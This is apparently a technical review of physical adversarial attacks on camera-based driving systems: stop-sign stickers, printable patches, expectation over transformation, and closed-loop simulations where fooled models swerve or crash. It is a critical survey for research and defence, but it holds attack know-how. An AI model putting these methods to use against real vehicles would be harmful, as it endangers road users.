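# Physical-world adversarial attacks on vision-based vehicle control, and tests of them with augmented reality

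## How a camera steers a vehicle, and what an adversarial example is

Many driver-assistance and self-driving systems steer and brake based on what neural networks detect in camera images. Some rely almost entirely on cameras. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems, for example, use neither laser scanners nor radar (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025, *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*). In an adversarial attack, someone designs a pattern that causes the network to make an error, such as misreading a stop sign, detecting a lane that does not exist or turning the wheel on a straight road. If the pattern appears physically in front of the camera, as a sticker, a poster or a beam of light, researchers call it a physical-world attack. A pattern that fools a network on a computer does not necessarily change what a moving vehicle does, mostly because of the hardware and software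 between the camera and the wheels.

### From the lens to the wheels

A vehicle's camera alters an image in many steps before the driving software reads it. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of security research on vehicle cameras, describes these steps in order. Light from the scene passes through one or more lenses and falls on a sensor, an array of thousands or millions of light-sensitive elements. These elements cannot tell colours apart, so a mosaic of tiny filters sits on top of them; the most common mosaic repeats a square of one red, one blue and two green filters. A circuit then turns the measured light into numbers. In many sensors it does this line by line, so the top and bottom of a frame record slightly different moments. Automotive sensors also often merge several exposures to cover a wider range of brightness.

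The image signal processor then works out the missing colours at each pixel, reduces the number of brightness levels, corrects tone, removes noise, crops or rescales the picture and often compresses it. The software at the end of the chain can also adjust the exposure of later frames. Any of these steps can blur or recolour fine detail that an attacker computed for a finished image file.

In a modular stack (driving software built from separate parts), a detector then finds and labels the objects in the frame, while other networks mark lane lines or drivable surface. A tracker links detections from frame to frame and acts on an object only once it has appeared consistently, so an error in a single frame often has no effect. The planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. This is usually a PID controller, which corrects the vehicle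 according to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues stress that each part relies on the previous part's output with little redundancy, so perception errors can spread and grow through the later parts. The tracker helps against brief errors, but much less against one that lasts the whole time the vehicle is approaching a sign.

An end-to-end driving model replaces most of this with one network that maps camera images to steering, speed or a planned path. In the late 1980s, ALVINN steered a vehicle on public roads with a three-layer network, and in 2016 NVIDIA engineers did the same with a deeper network fed by a single front camera. Current models are more elaborate. The four planners studied in *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) turn the views of several cameras into a map of features seen from above, score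 a fixed list of candidate paths against that map, and output the path with the highest score. Three of the four choose from lists of 4,096 to 16,384 paths. The scores of a safe path and an unsafe one may be so close that a small disturbance in the image makes the planner choose a quite different path.

In practice the two designs overlap. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined nine open-source driving agents from a competition held in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. All nine used colour images. In six, the network predicted waypoints (points along the desired path) and a PID controller followed them. Two of those six also had a GPS rule: if the waypoints pointed too far from the next point on the route, the agent ignored the network and steered towards the route point. When Wong and colleagues attacked three of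 the agents, some patches corrupted the network's predictions, but the controller or the GPS rule overrode them. The planners in *Off the Rails* had no comparable check after the scoring step. The results on them therefore apply to the planner alone, and a vehicle with such a check after the planner might behave better.

### The definition and its mathematics

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label they had chosen. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. Random noise does far less damage. One network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly when noise had made them barely readable, while adversarial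 changes a fraction of that size made the networks they were designed for get every digit wrong.

Later work mostly turns the problem round, fixing the size of the change and looking for the worst error within that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

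Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the model's trained parameters and $\delta$ the change to the image. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's output is. $S$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. Very often it consists of all changes that shift no pixel value by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a weighted sum to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds the results, and the weights have average size $m$. An attacker who shifts every input by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the total by $\varepsilon m n$. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of one brightness level (1/255), the total moves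 by about 3.9, though no single input has visibly changed. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes once in which direction each pixel would have to move to increase the loss, and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

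$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, works out the direction afresh at each step, and pulls the image back inside the permitted set whenever it strays outside:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

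PGD is the usual benchmark for attacks of this kind, and some evidence supports that use. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several small test images and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated points with higher loss that gradient methods rarely find.

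For a driving model, the wrong output is usually a number or a path. An attacker may want the largest possible error or a particular one, such as a full stop or a right turn. *UniAda* (2026) describes an attack on steering and acceleration together and reports its effect in degrees and kilometres per hour. On one of the models in that study, every rival method sometimes pushed the output in a direction the attacker had not intended, so a large error may not be the one the attacker wanted.

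The choice of loss also matters. Bouzidi and colleagues compared an objective based on unsafe driving (rushing forward, drifting off the road, braking abruptly) with an earlier attack that maximised the model's training loss, using the same optimiser and the same limit on pixel changes. The safety-based objective did more harm on all four planners and produced at-fault collisions in 26 to 51% of benchmark scenarios, depending on the planner. Those figures assume an attacker who can alter pixels and has full knowledge of the planner.

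With an adversarial patch, the attacker may instead change one confined region of the image as much as desired but must leave the rest alone, so the set $S$ contains every possible colouring of that region. A patch is usually easy to see, but it suits physical attacks because someone can print it and put it somewhere. They could not do that with a faint change spread over the whole camera image.

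### What the attacker knows

Both formulas need the gradient of the loss, and computing it requires the model's parameters. An attacker who has the parameters has white-box access. Without them, the attacker has black-box access and needs another method, of which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) distinguishes two. In a query-based attack, the attacker repeatedly sends inputs to the target model and adjusts the pattern according to the outputs. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker builds the pattern on a surrogate, a model whose parameters the attacker has, without querying the target, hoping that the target will make the same mistake.

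A mixed strategy uses queries to train the surrogate. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) sent 800 queries to commercial classifiers run by Amazon and Google, trained surrogates on the answers, and made adversarial examples against the surrogates. These examples fooled Amazon's system 96% of the time and Google's 89%.

Adversarial examples made for one network can transfer to others, but their success rate varies widely. In the first experiments, by Szegedy and colleagues, examples made for one network caused error rates of 2 to 87% on other networks. The highest rate came from two simple linear classifiers that differed in a single training setting, and the lowest from pairs with different architectures. Transfer also does not work equally well in both directions. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network to resist attack and compared it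 with a similar network that lacked this training. Examples made on the ordinary network fooled the resistant one 20% of the time, compared with 41% in the other direction.

Published transfer rates are probably also too high. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the common practice of testing transfer from one standard, undefended surrogate can overestimate how well attacks transfer. Under stricter protocols, success against the target fell substantially even where success against the surrogate stayed high.

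Studies of vehicles often assume that the attacker's access falls between these two kinds. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the attacker has the parameters of the vision model, perhaps because the developer took it from a public repository, but no access to the controller, the GPS rules or the other sensors. Strategies for stopping a vehicle often worked across their agents, while steering attacks had to be tailored to each one. Reusing a strategy is a weaker result than transfer, because the attacker may still have to compute a new patch for each agent.

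### Where the change enters the chain

*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) classifies an attack as digital if it happens after the camera has formed the image and as physical if it happens before. A digital attacker edits pixel values, for instance by breaking into the connection between the camera and the computer, and so controls them exactly. A physical attacker changes the scene or the light and can't control exactly how the camera records the change.

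Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, add the missing steps to the definition. The image that reaches the model becomes

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + R\big(M(\delta), c\big),$$

where $M$ stands for manufacture (printing the pattern, say, or projecting it), $R$ for the camera's re-sampling of the result, and $c$ for the conditions at that moment, such as weather, distance and viewing angle. The attacker chooses $\delta$ but has limited control over $M$ and almost none over $c$. Tiny changes tend to vanish along the way, and for this reason most physical attacks use visible patches. Wang and colleagues accordingly replace the strict limit on pixel changes with a looser requirement that people should not find the object suspicious.

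An adversarial pattern can survive being printed and photographed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed faintly altered images, photographed them with a phone, and found that a large share still fooled the classifier, even though their method did not account for the camera. Later attackers do account for it, most often through expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a pattern for its average effect over many simulated views.

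In this literature, an attack called "physical" has not always been tested with a physical object. Bouzidi and colleagues use the word for a patch that represents a sticker on a nearby car, but they pasted the patch into the camera image with software and did not print it. Such a test can account for the patch's size and position, but not for how ink, glare and a real sensor would change it.

### Three things called augmented reality

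Augmented reality means adding virtual content to a view of the real world. In writing about attacks on machine vision, the term refers to three different arrangements.

An overlay is a virtual object, such as a sign or patch, that software draws in the right perspective into the camera image of a real, moving vehicle before the driving software processes the image. By the definition above, an overlay is a digital change because software adds it after the camera captures the image, although it imitates a physical change. A test with an overlay therefore cannot show whether a printed version would still work when captured through the lens and sensor.

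A projection attack is fully physical because it shines an image onto a real surface, where any camera or person present can see it. Kühr and colleagues group projected images with images on displays because an attacker can change both as the situation develops. *Beyond Crash* (2026) includes a test of a display attack, where patterns on a phone screen shifted a physical test vehicle's steering to the left or right.

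The third arrangement is a headset worn by a person. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality* (2026) covers attacks in which the headset's camera and operating system work properly, but an application shows the wearer misleading virtual content. No vehicle acts on the picture. The rest of this report covers overlays and projections.

### From still images to the road

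Tests of these attacks range from easy to run but artificial to realistic but hard to run. In open-loop testing, researchers run a model on still images or recorded drives, so its output does not affect what it sees next. In closed-loop simulation, the output does affect the next view, so a wrong turn changes what the model sees. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that covers software-only tests, tests that include real hardware, and vehicle-in-the-loop tests, where a real vehicle moves while some or all of its sensor input is simulated. The most realistic tests expose a real vehicle to a real object or projection. Most studies use the easier methods. *AD²* (2026) notes that earlier work largely tested single modules in isolation, with very little on end-to-end driving in closed loop. Wong and colleagues argue that other researchers can seldom reproduce road tests, because each depends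 on one particular vehicle and site.

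## Printed attacks photographed under controlled conditions

In the simplest test of a physical attack, researchers print a pattern, photograph it and give the photograph to a neural network, without using a vehicle. This only shows whether the pattern still causes an error after a camera has recorded it. A pattern that fails this test is unlikely to affect a vehicle. In 2017, some researchers thought that printed patterns would mostly fail once the camera moved.

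### From the image file to the camera frame

Printing is the first step that degrades an attack pattern, because a printer can produce only some of the colours in an image file and gets many of those slightly wrong. Wang and colleagues note that a high-resolution printer preserves more of a pattern's detail, and that smooth art paper takes ink better than whiteboard paper. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of printing on six pictures, using a colour laser printer and a phone. Their image classifier recognised five of the six unaltered pictures, both as files and as prints. PGD changes of at most 4 brightness levels out of 255 made it misclassify all six files, but it recognised three of the altered pictures after they were printed and photographed. Xu and colleagues consider printing the main obstacle in their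 set-up. Their sample is tiny, though the count was also three at limits of 2 and 8 levels.

Lighting and camera exposure do little harm to an attack if they only make the whole picture lighter or darker. Kurakin and colleagues tested this in software on 1,000 images. They calculated a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly again after a change to the picture. They compared three attacks: FGSM, an iterative version similar to PGD, and a "least likely class" attack, which takes many steps towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the examples from the first two attacks and fewer than 20% from the third. Extreme exposure does more harm, because pixels beyond the sensor's range all record its maximum or minimum value, and any pattern there disappears.

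Distance does more damage. An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ covers

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

pixels of the frame, where $f$ is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. With $f = 1200$, a stop sign 0.75 m wide spans 90 pixels at 10 m and 22.5 at 40 m. A 10 cm sticker on it spans 12 pixels and 3. A detail 1 cm wide within the sticker covers about one pixel at 10 m and a third of a pixel at 40 m, where the sensor averages it with its surroundings. Distance therefore destroys finely detailed patterns first, and small stickers before large ones. A slanted view squeezes the pattern in one direction. Seen from 60 degrees to the side, the sign at 10 m is only about 45 pixels wide, though as tall as before.

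Blur spreads each point over its neighbours, and for a moving vehicle it is worst close to the sign. If a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and the sign stands 3 m to the side of the camera's line of sight, the sign moves 3.6 pixels across the frame during a 0.01-second exposure when it is 10 m away, but only about 0.2 pixels when it is 40 m away. So details that are too small to register at 40 m may smear at 10 m. In Kurakin and colleagues' software tests, blur, random noise and JPEG compression (which discards fine detail to save space) disrupted adversarial examples far more than changes in brightness or contrast did. They destroyed up to 80 or 90% of the examples from the iterative attacks, while FGSM examples held up best.

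Image processing also varies between camera models. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks that account for the optics, sensor and image processor, and that exploit slight differences between cameras to target one type. The same differences can hinder an attacker who does not know which camera will capture the pattern. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites evidence that these differences strongly affect how stable a patch attack is.

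Finally, the software often shrinks the frame before passing it to the network, which can remove most of the detail from a patch that the camera resolved well. If the camera's frame is 1,920 pixels wide and the detector works on images 416 pixels wide, the sign at 10 m shrinks from 90 pixels to about 20, and the sticker from 12 to fewer than 3.

### The dispute over distance

In their main experiment, Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed pictures with a phone. This combined most of these changes, but not large variations in distance and angle. They took the photographs from roughly straight ahead in ordinary indoor light. For each attack and each limit on the pixel changes, they used 102 randomly chosen images. The destruction rates were as follows.

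| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | FGSM | Iterative attack | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

FGSM is the crudest of the three attacks, but it lost the least effectiveness when the pictures were printed and photographed. At its largest setting, the network misclassified 64% of the photographs, compared with 20% of the photographs of unaltered pictures. The iterative attacks are more effective on image files, but they make subtler changes, which printing and photography tend to destroy. They did no better when Kurakin and colleagues kept only pictures on which the attack had worked with high confidence as a file. The destruction rate of the iterative attack at a limit of 16 rose from 40% to 60%.

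A year later, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car's camera views a sign from more than one place. They printed 100 cropped photographs of stop signs on A4 paper, along with three adversarial versions of each, and photographed the sheets from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Because the sheets were so small, they considered this equivalent to viewing a real sign from a few metres away. With the iterative attack, YOLO, a widely used object detector, found 29% of the adversarial signs at 0.5 m, compared with 65% of the clean ones. At 1.5 m it found 27% of the adversarial signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the attack had almost no effect.

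Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a webcam on the windscreen. In one case the detector misidentified an adversarial sign as a sports ball in two frames. Otherwise, its results for the adversarial signs were similar to those for the clean prints. They argued that a simple majority vote over successive frames could protect a vehicle, since a pattern that works at only one distance would cause errors in only a few frames.

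The evidence was weaker than the claim in the paper's title. At 1.5 m the detector missed 72% of the clean signs, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack was inefficient because it was aimed at the detector's entire output, including many values unrelated to stop signs. One of their own results also counted against the title, since coarser FGSM patterns computed against a sign classifier reduced detection to 70% of the clean rate at 0.5 m and to 23% at 1.5 m. It seems that each pattern worked best at a particular distance, and none of these attacks was designed for more than one. Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could build an example that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

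### Computing a pattern for many views at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built such examples with expectation over transformation (EOT). Their method looks for a pattern $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^* \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\Big].$$

$T$ is a range of conditions that the attacker chooses in advance, and $t$ is one random draw from it, such as a particular rotation, size and brightness. $P(y^* \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label $y^*$ when given the pattern under those conditions. The second part penalises visible difference from the original $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty. At each step the computer draws a batch of random views, calculates how to improve the pattern for each one, and applies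 the average change. Changes that help in most views accumulate, while those that help in one view and hurt in others tend to cancel out.

For a solid object, $t$ includes rendering the object with the pattern wrapped around it. Athalye and colleagues used a white-box attack on a standard classifier to optimise patterns for a turtle and a baseball, had both 3D-printed in colour, and took 100 photographs of each from many sides. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle, as intended, in 82% of its photographs and gave another wrong label in 16%. It labelled the baseball an espresso, also as intended, in 59% of its photographs and gave another wrong label in 31%. It always recognised unaltered prints of both objects correctly.

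EOT counters the losses caused by changes in viewpoint, lighting and noise, but only within the range that the attacker simulated. Athalye and colleagues say that it guarantees nothing outside that range, and that a wider range generally requires a more visible pattern. A sign grows fourfold in the image as a car approaches from 40 m to 10 m, whereas the simulated camera distances for the printed turtle and baseball differed by a factor of only 1.2. The turtle therefore answers Lu and colleagues' objection much better for angle than for distance.

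It was also an attack on a classifier, whereas Lu and colleagues' claim was about detectors. They soon revised that claim. In December 2017, three of the four published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), which reports physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The attack needed large, visible changes.

Two further terms in an attacker's objective deal with the printer and with fine detail. Xu and colleagues trace both to early work on printed eyeglass frames that fooled a face recognition system. The non-printability score is

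$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat p \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat p - p'|,$$

where $R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the pattern and $P$ the set of colours that the printer can produce. If a colour in the pattern exactly matches a printable one, one factor in its product is zero and the colour adds nothing to the score. A colour far from everything printable adds a lot. Minimising the score along with the attack's main loss steers the pattern towards colours that will come out roughly as computed. Athalye and colleagues dealt with colour differently, by treating printing errors as one more random transformation. Their printer's colours varied from one print to the next, so a fixed list of printable colours would have been of limited use.

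The smoothness term, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the pattern $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \sum_{i,j} \big(|\pi_{i,j+1} - \pi_{i,j}| + |\pi_{i+1,j} - \pi_{i,j}|\big).$$

Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between adjacent pixels. In a square of 10 by 10 pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1, a checkerboard has a total variation of 180, while a pattern that is black on the left half and white on the right has a total variation of 10. From far away the checkerboard blends into grey, but the two halves remain visible. Penalising total variation therefore favours larger patches of colour, which are more likely to survive distance, blur and compression.

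Xu and colleagues tried a more direct remedy by including the real printer and camera in the optimisation. After each step they printed the altered pictures, photographed them and measured the network's error on the photographs. To compute the next change, they assumed that brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, which is roughly true. With PGD changes of at most 4 levels, the classifier got three of the six printed pictures right without this feedback and none with it. So even faint changes can survive printing if the attacker can test them on the equipment. The test used one printer and one phone, and did not examine the effect of distance.

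### Stickers on a real stop sign

The best-known road-sign experiment of this period is by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They combined an average over many views with the non-printability score:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \|M\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\big).$$

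The mask $M$ confines the change $\delta$ to chosen areas of the sign, since an attacker can't repaint the background. $J$ measures how far the classifier $f_\theta$ is from giving the label $y^*$, and $T_i$ moves the pattern with the sign when the view changes. The method differs from Athalye and colleagues' mainly in $X$, which contains real photographs of signs at different distances, angles and light levels as well as artificial variations. Eykholt and colleagues thought simulated changes alone might miss some physical effects.

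In a stationary test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 m) and up to 60 degrees to the side. They counted an image as a success only if the classifier gave the intended label, Speed Limit 45, and had recognised an unaltered sign from the same position. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign succeeded in all 15 images. A second design, made to resemble graffiti, succeeded in 10. In a drive-by test, they filmed from a car that approached from about 250 feet (76 m) at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The first set of stickers succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. A poster that covered the whole sign and changed it more subtly succeeded in every image in both tests.

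With success rates this high, the majority vote that Lu and colleagues recommended would tend to confirm the wrong label. The two experiments do not contradict each other, because Lu and colleagues' detector had to find the sign in the frame, while Eykholt and colleagues cropped every frame to the sign by hand before giving it to the classifier. When they later used partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the classifier gave a wrong label in about 90% of cases and the label the attack was meant to produce in about 70%.

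The classifier was also small. It had three convolutional layers, distinguished 17 types of American road sign and scored 91% on its test set. It had no output for "no sign", so it assigned every picture to one of those 17 types. At some positions, the wrong label won only narrowly. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, for example, the classifier gave Speed Limit 45 a confidence of 37% and Stop 31%. The method also worked on other networks. Similar stickers made a second sign classifier, trained mostly on German signs, classify a stop sign as Speed Limit 80 in 80% of stationary images and 87.5% of drive-by frames. A sticker on a microwave oven made Inception-v3, a much larger general classifier, label the oven a phone from 9 of 10 positions.

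The well-known 100% success rate comes from 15 photographs. If one treats the camera positions as a random sample, 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true rate of around 80%. The attackers had white-box access, the road was straight, and the network did not control the car. The results therefore cannot show that a vehicle with a detector, a tracker and a planner would have driven past the sign.

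### Tests on embedded hardware and across detectors

Most of the 2017 experiments used phones or webcams and ran the network on a separate computer. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) used a Quanser QCar, a research vehicle with its own camera and onboard computer. They trained a version of YOLO on traffic signs pasted into backgrounds from that camera, with the lens distortion reproduced. They then used a generative network to compute patches that looked somewhat like a peacock, a dog or a bear and less like noise. They mounted each printed patch on a stop sign and recorded the detector's confidence for 15 seconds while the vehicle stood still.

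They also repeated every measurement with plain white and black squares of the same size. Any object stuck on a sign hides part of it. Without this control, a researcher can mistake the effect of covering the sign for the effect of the pattern. The table gives the average change in confidence for the largest patches.

| Distance | Confidence, clean sign | White square | Black square | Optimised patches |
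|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.29 to −0.31 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

At 0.30 m, most of the drop in confidence came from covering the sign, and the optimised patterns added only 0.05 to 0.13. At 0.60 m, a plain black square lowered confidence more than any of them. The strongest evidence that the pattern itself matters is that the smallest patches lowered confidence by 0.13 to 0.22 at 0.30 m, while plain squares of that size had almost no effect. The decline with distance is consistent with the patches filling less of the image. The largest filled 14.2% at 0.30 m and would have filled about 1.6% at 0.90 m, since area shrinks with the square of the distance. D'Urso and colleagues measured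 confidence, not missed signs, so whether a given drop would have made the detector miss the sign depends on the threshold a vehicle uses.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) also calls for size-matched controls, and extends the requirement to tests of defences. Without these controls, a defence may be credited with suppressing an effect that came partly from the mere presence of an object. The study used measured ink colours and photographed printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles from almost directly above. The attack's rate was 12.1% in simulation, and the photographs put an upper limit of 13.3% on its physical rate. These figures are consistent, but the physical sample was too small to reveal any gap between simulation and reality.

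Other recent work tries to improve transfer between detectors. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe one such attack, AdvAD, in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. It optimises one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight of each during optimisation. The researchers tested the patch on those two detectors and on a third, SSD, which they had not used in the optimisation. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects, mislabels them or reports ones that aren't there. On the MS-COCO image collection, SSD scored 56.9 with a plain grey patch pasted onto the objects and 32.1 with the AdvAD patch. The best rival patch, optimised on YOLOv5 alone, lowered SSD's score to 37.5.

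That is a real but moderate improvement in transfer, and it was measured on only one unseen detector. The average scores across all three detectors favor AdvAD because it was trained on two of them. Removing the smoothness term made the patch much weaker against Faster R-CNN, where mAP rose from 29.3 to 37.8, but made almost no difference on SSD. All these scores come from patches added to image files. Zhu and colleagues also photographed printed patches indoors and outdoors, and they describe the success rates as high. They give example pictures but no rates, so the printed results can't be compared with the digital ones.

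Recent studies that count physical outcomes mostly use small tests at short distances. *AdvScene* (2026), which proposes a framework for testing patches in realistic scenes, describes evaluation in the field as still limited. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) includes a pilot with a printed patch on a bottle, photographed from 40 to 54 cm. YOLOv5 classified the bottle as a chair from the front and as a television or monitor at a slight tilt. When the researchers moved the patch to two other bottles, the detector still recognised both as bottles but drew their bounding boxes incorrectly. The pilot reports one outcome for each of four conditions.

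*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) is more systematic, with 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. People wore printed patches 24 cm square, and the attack worked best at 1 to 1.5 m from the camera. With the camera in the earlier example, such a patch spans 192 pixels at 1.5 m and only 19 at 15 m. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs well over 10 m to stop, so to cause a collision, the patch would have to hide the pedestrian from the detector at distances far beyond those where it worked best.

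## What a fooled model does to a simulated vehicle

A closed-loop simulation can show whether a model's error changes what the vehicle does. In some tests, adversarial patterns have made vehicles run stop signs, leave the road and hit barriers. In others, the vehicle drove normally despite the model's errors.

### Why errors often do not reach the wheels

A tracker can keep track of an object through a gap in detection, because it drops the object only after the detector has missed it in $R$ successive frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists $R$ as 5 in Autoware.AI and 6 in Baidu Apollo, two open driving systems, and 40 in a research paper.

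Suppose $R$ is 30, which is 1.5 seconds at 20 frames per second, and a pattern makes the detector miss the sign in each frame with probability 0.8. If the misses are independent, the probability of thirty in a row is

$$0.8^{30} \approx 0.001.$$

Even over a 200-frame approach, the chance of such a run is only about 4%. But with $R = 6$, any given six frames have a 26% chance of all being misses, so the tracker would soon lose the sign. An attack that is likely to succeed against one tracker can therefore be almost certain to fail against another, even with the same success rate per frame.

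Real misses are correlated, however. Successive frames show the sign at nearly the same size, angle and brightness, so whatever caused one miss will probably cause the next. In the extreme case, a pattern causes a miss in every frame of 80% of approaches and in no frame of the other 20%. The average miss rate is still 0.8, but the probability of thirty misses in a row is now also 0.8. Real attacks fall between this extreme and independent misses, so predicting what a vehicle will do requires knowing how long runs of misses last as well as the average miss rate.

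For steering, what matters is how long an error lasts. If a car with wheelbase $L$ travels at speed $v$ and its front wheels are wrongly turned by a small angle $\delta$, it moves sideways by about

$$y \approx \frac{v^2 \tan\delta}{2L}\,t^2$$

in time $t$. At 20 m/s, with a wheelbase of 2.7 m, an error of 0.6 degrees moves the car about 0.8 m in one second if nothing corrects it. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, calculate that a car in the middle of a typical US highway lane crosses the line after 0.735 m. But the distance grows with the square of time, so the same error lasting a twentieth of a second moves the car only 2 mm. Vehicles also limit how quickly the steering can turn. In the system that Sato and colleagues studied, one fooled frame could shift the car by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph before the next frame arrived.

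Feedback reduces the effect further. If the controller steers back by 1 degree for every metre the car is off centre, a constant error of 0.6 degrees pushes the car only 0.6 m sideways before the correction cancels it, and the car stays just inside its lane. To push it further, the pattern would have to cause a larger error or corrupt the model's estimate of the car's position.

When a vehicle turns, its camera also views the pattern from a new position. Von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023) point out in *DeepManeuver* that a pattern computed from images recorded on the normal course becomes weaker the further it pushes the vehicle off that course, because the camera's view resembles those images less.

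### Lines painted on a virtual road

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on the road in the CARLA simulator and tested two end-to-end driving models supplied with it. One model had learned by imitating human drivers and the other by trial and error. The attack did not use the models' parameters. The researchers ran a simulated drive with each pattern of lines and scored the result. Each search started with 400 random patterns, then used Bayesian optimisation to choose 600 more. This method uses the scores so far to estimate statistically how the score depends on the pattern, and tries patterns that are likely to beat the best one found.

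The table shows what happened to the imitation model in 600 runs of the search, using the most effective of three scores.

| Intended manoeuvre | Entered the opposite lane | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 99.8% | 0% |
| Straight road | 77.3% | 7.5% |
| Right turn | 100% | 95.2% |

These figures are shares of the search's own runs, and the search concentrates on patterns similar to those that have already worked, so they do not give the probability that any single pattern would cause a crash. The difference between the manoeuvres is more informative. Boloor and colleagues examined the network's internal activity and found signs that during right turns it responded to the painted lines partly as if they were a kerb or barrier of the kind it usually encountered in left turns, and so steered sharply left.

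One of the less effective scores added up the steering angles. On the straight road, 99% of the runs that used it were safe. In a successful attack, the car swerved and then steered back, so the angles largely cancelled out and the total was almost the same as in a failed attack. The model had learned to recover because its training included drives that started from randomly shifted positions. Adding up the absolute differences from the normal steering avoided the problem, and the figures in the table come from runs that used this score.

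Boloor and colleagues also tried to use painted lines to send the car along a route they chose, without causing a collision or a lane violation. This was much harder than just causing an error. They got the car to go straight instead of turning right in 25.9% of attempts, but never got it to turn left instead of going straight.

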